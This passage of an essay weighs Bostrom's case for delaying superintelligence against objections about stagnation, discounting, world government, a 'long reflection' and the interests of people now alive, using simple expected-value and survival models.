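One assumption is that value is linear in resources, so that settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one. Bostrom's argument needs only a significant part of what matters to grow this way. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, examines the alternative, that value has a ceiling. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people, and notes that hardly anyone would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction for a small chance of something better. If such a world is already close to the ceiling, a delay loses even less value than Bostrom supposed, because humanity could still reach most of what is possible. Extinction would still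 lose everything, so giving up linearity does not weaken the preference for safety over speed. It does make the far future count for less against the interests of people alive today, whose interests are Matthew Barnett's concern.

Another assumption is that people are replaceable. Bostrom's total utilitarian would see no loss if everyone alive died painlessly and an equally happy population took over their work. About 62 million people die each year. A total utilitarian counts the years they lose, but gives them no more weight than the same years in lives that have not begun. Many people reject this and would consider a long delay a serious harm even if humanity ends up in the same place.

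The third assumption is that delay leaves the value of the eventual civilisation unchanged. Matthew Barnett thinks this is empirically weak, and I think this is his most damaging objection. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, so a delay of 10 million years would last more than thirty times as long. People who fear that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future can hardly assume that so much cultural and biological change would do no harm. A delay that raised the chance of survival from 50 to 51 per cent would be a net loss if it made the resulting civilisation more than 2 per cent worse on average. The change might also be for the better, since descendants with more time could become wiser. The objection also applies to halts of realistic length, because a totalitarian regime could change a society's values within one generation.

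Finally, Bostrom assumes that a good life counts equally whenever it occurs. He says his conclusion about waste could survive some discounting of the future. The waste would still be huge, but the 10-million-year figure holds only if the discount rate is below about two billionths a year. At 1 per cent a year, a delay of about two years would cancel the gain from raising the chance of survival from 50 to 51 per cent. Philosophers have good reasons to reject high rates over long periods, however. At 1 per cent a year, one death today would count as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

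### When safety costs too much

MacAskill and Assadi develop the third objection into a case against always putting existential risk first. They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century, and that a strong world government would eliminate that risk. But this government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

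They separate two effects of any such decision. If P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the average value of the future when humanity does avoid it, then

change in expected value = (change in P) × old K + new P × (change in K)

If the old K is 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 through greater safety and subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 through the worse future, so the result is 95 instead of 99. Someone who considered only the risk of catastrophe would still choose the world government.

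The numbers are invented, and a 10 per cent risk of extinction would reverse the answer, because the government would then raise the expected value from 90 to 95. The example also depends on the 5 per cent loss lasting forever. If later generations could repeal the authoritarian laws after 500 years, the loss would be trivial compared with even a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The weight this kind of damage deserves therefore depends on whether lock-in is possible, which is uncertain.

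### Why stagnation counts as a catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, and he lists permanent stagnation as one form. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His possible examples include a world that renounces further technological progress.

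Even if people in a stagnant world were content, humanity would lose what it could otherwise have achieved. If 10 billion people lived happily on Earth until the Sun made it uninhabitable, they would have used one star out of the ten trillion in Bostrom's calculation. But if value has a low ceiling, this world might already be near it. Contented stagnation is therefore a catastrophe only on some views of value, while oppressive stagnation that nobody could escape would be a catastrophe on almost any view.

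Technology could stagnate without anyone intending it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes how a temporary pause on AI could continue indefinitely, even though each generation meant to end it. People fear immediate dangers more than distant ones, so each time the date for resuming arrives, they may prefer to wait a little longer. Even people whose preferences are consistent over time could keep delaying. If officials are usually healthy and middle-aged, each new group can reasonably prefer to leave the risk to its successors. Competition would normally prevent this procrastination, so Bostrom worries about it most under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

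Matthew Barnett adds that people who lived under a stable ban for centuries might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. He doesn't think this especially likely. But he finds it paradoxical that people who want to prevent existential catastrophe would support a regime that had a significant chance of causing one.

### Stopping at a dangerous level

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill also worries that humanity might stall after inventing terrible weapons but before inventing good defences against them. He compares humanity in that position to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes, who will eventually fall if she stays where she is.

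A small annual risk adds up over a long halt. The table assumes that it never changes.

| Annual risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A society with a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction would probably notice nothing wrong for several generations, yet it would be more likely than not to die out within a thousand years.

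The safety of a halt therefore depends heavily on which technologies exist when it begins. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, but he attributes most of it to technologies that do not yet exist in their dangerous form. He puts the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and from nuclear war at only about one in 1,000. If a halt left humanity facing only the pandemic risk, at one in 30 each century, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 71 per cent, and 10,000 years about 3 per cent. If the halt began early enough to prevent the worst engineered diseases too, stagnation could be fairly safe for a long time. Nobody knows whether a halt today would be early enough.

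Continued development is also dangerous, so the long-run case for a halt depends on whether progress eventually brings safety. Suppose development carries a risk of 0.3 per cent a year for a century, after which the risk almost disappears. Humanity would have a 74 per cent chance of surviving that century. If a halt carried a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity's overall chance of survival would be higher under the halt for the first 300 years and lower after that. A short halt would add its own risk before the dangerous century, so it could help only if people used the time to make that century safer.

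In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to expect progress to bring safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. In his model, faster growth can raise the risk in the short run but shorten the period when a society can destroy itself and is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. The model may be too optimistic about AI, since AI would create both the wealth and the danger, and the wealth might arrive too quickly for governments to spend it on protection.

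### Whether a world government would end the danger

The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that the risk of extinction is unusually high now, will stay high for a few centuries and will then fall permanently to a very low level. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown that the value of reducing risk today depends heavily on that permanent fall. In his simplest model, which has no such fall, removing all of this century's risk is worth at most as much as this century itself, according to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*.

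Ord's estimate of one in six illustrates why. If every century is worth 1 and humanity has a five-in-six chance of surviving each, the expected future is worth 5 centuries. Removing this century's risk raises that to 6. The gain would be one century at any constant risk, because a lower risk makes the expected future longer but leaves less risk to remove. If the risk instead stays at one in six for two centuries and then drops to one in 1,000, the expected future is worth about 695 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds another 139.

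In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) offer a reason to expect the drop. They argue that the world will probably unite under institutions that make wars between states much rarer, settle disputes with an authority people accept, and help governments cooperate. These institutions could form a world state or a voluntary union like a much stronger European Union. Great powers would no longer fight each other or rush to build dangerous weapons. Governments could more easily share vaccines and cut emissions, and could redirect some of the $2.4 trillion the world spent on armed forces in 2023.

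They draw the prediction from several schools of international relations. Some realists, who think states mainly seek security, concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons would force states to accept a common power. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states also want others to recognise their equal standing. He thinks only a world state could guarantee this, and that one is therefore inevitable, probably within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, democracy and international institutions to bind countries together. Trade rose from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022.

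This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the rise in trade came before 2008. The theories also disagree about why states would unite and what they would create. The realist John Mearsheimer expects no world government at all, partly because oceans make distant countries hard to conquer. Jebari and Adler answer that drones, satellites and cyberattacks have made distance less of an obstacle. That helps explain how one country might dominate the world, but not why the others would consent.

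Thorstad objects that a world government might not reduce risk by much. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a government responsible for everyone would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending rivalry between states. This is a good answer for nuclear war and arms races, but a weaker one for attacks by small groups. Jebari and Adler think terrorists are unlikely to cause extinction, but Bostrom's black balls include weapons that would let a few people do so.

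Even a 20-fold cut from Ord's level would leave a risk of one in 120 per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 92 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 years, but only about a one in 4,300 chance of lasting another 100,000. Jebari and Adler claim only that humanity would probably survive the next centuries, and perhaps millennia.

A totalitarian world state would also end great-power rivalry, perhaps more thoroughly than a union of democracies would. But if it were permanent, it would itself be an existential catastrophe, as *Beyond Existential Risk* notes. The state would also have to survive successions and revolts, and a civil war inside a state that owned every nuclear weapon could be as dangerous as a war between countries.

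### A long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have suggested that humanity should use a period of safety for a "long reflection", in which people would work out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible. According to Matthew Barnett, MacAskill suggested that it might last a million years. Ord places it only after humanity has brought existential risk down to a low level. This order is essential, because a 90 per cent chance of surviving a million years of reflection would require an annual risk of about one in ten million.

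A pause to debate values is attractive because a small improvement in them could matter for billions of years. If a century of debate made the future 1 per cent better, that gain would justify a delay of roughly 10 million years on Bostrom's assumptions, so losing a century would matter very little.

The idea assumes that reflection tends to improve people's values, but MacAskill and Assadi doubt that it would do so reliably. A dictator might find out what is good and not care, or avoid finding out in case it changed his mind. Very rich people might spend their spare resources on sincere but mistaken beliefs, for example by filling galaxies with temples to a god who does not exist. People can also settle on an error after a longer discussion, especially if dissenters gain nothing by continuing to argue.

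Somebody would also have to stop impatient groups from acting before the discussion was over. An authority that could do this everywhere for thousands of years would have much of the power of a world state, and Hanson's fear of a competent world government with bad values would apply to it. A totalitarian state would be the worst choice for this role because, although it could enforce the wait, the reflection would need open disagreement, which Popper thought scientific progress needed too.

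MacAskill and Assadi propose smaller steps that don't require one authority to govern the whole process. Countries could set expiry dates for treaties on space resources or the rights of digital minds. They could temporarily ban claims to territory beyond Earth, or agree to limit computing to delay AGI. People might use AI to help examine moral arguments. These measures would keep decisions open for a few decades, and they would do far less damage than a million-year regime if they were mistaken.

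### If people now alive matter most

Someone who cares mainly about people already alive will judge a halt differently. In 2003, Bostrom noted that such a person would have to balance safety against speed, because people who die during a delay gain nothing from what comes after it. In a 2026 paper, he analyzed this tradeoff for superintelligence, deliberately leaving future generations aside.

He supposes that people today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

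That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33 per cent. With a one in ten chance of 1,400 years and otherwise no gain, the limit would be about 77 per cent.

When waiting can make the technology safer, Bostrom usually finds that a modest delay is best. His formula can also show how the answer changes if all future generations count. The table below assumes that the risk of catastrophe at launch falls by a tenth each year. People now alive face a 2.5 per cent annual chance of death while they wait. For humanity as a whole, the only drawback of waiting is a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction from other causes.

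| Risk if launched today | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for all future generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 42 years |

People now alive should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, while someone concerned with all future generations should wait until it is below 1 per cent. Even then, the best wait is decades, not 10 million years, because other dangers continue in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which also weighs a one-off danger against continuing ones, finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

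Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until AGI exists, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, since researchers would learn most from studying the real system. He adds that old, sick and poor people have the strongest interest in speed, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Effective treatments for ageing would weaken the case for hurrying, because people could then live long enough to wait decades for a safer launch.

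In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this reasoning leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about, and that most people would be horrified by the gambles it recommends. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The risk a person would accept also depends heavily on how much they value a longer life. Someone who thought 1,400 years of life only twice as good as 40 would accept at most a 50 per cent risk, and someone who thought it a tenth better would accept at most about 9 per cent.

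In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more complicated view. He had also planned to analyse the timing from the perspective of existential risk, but he says in his introduction to the forum version that he set that work aside and might never do it.

For people now alive, a long halt would be almost the same as a permanent one. If they had a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, about 22 per cent of them would still be alive after 60 years, and 8 per cent after a century. Most would die before a hundred-year ban ended, so they would miss any cure it delayed and spend the rest of their lives under whatever government enforced it.
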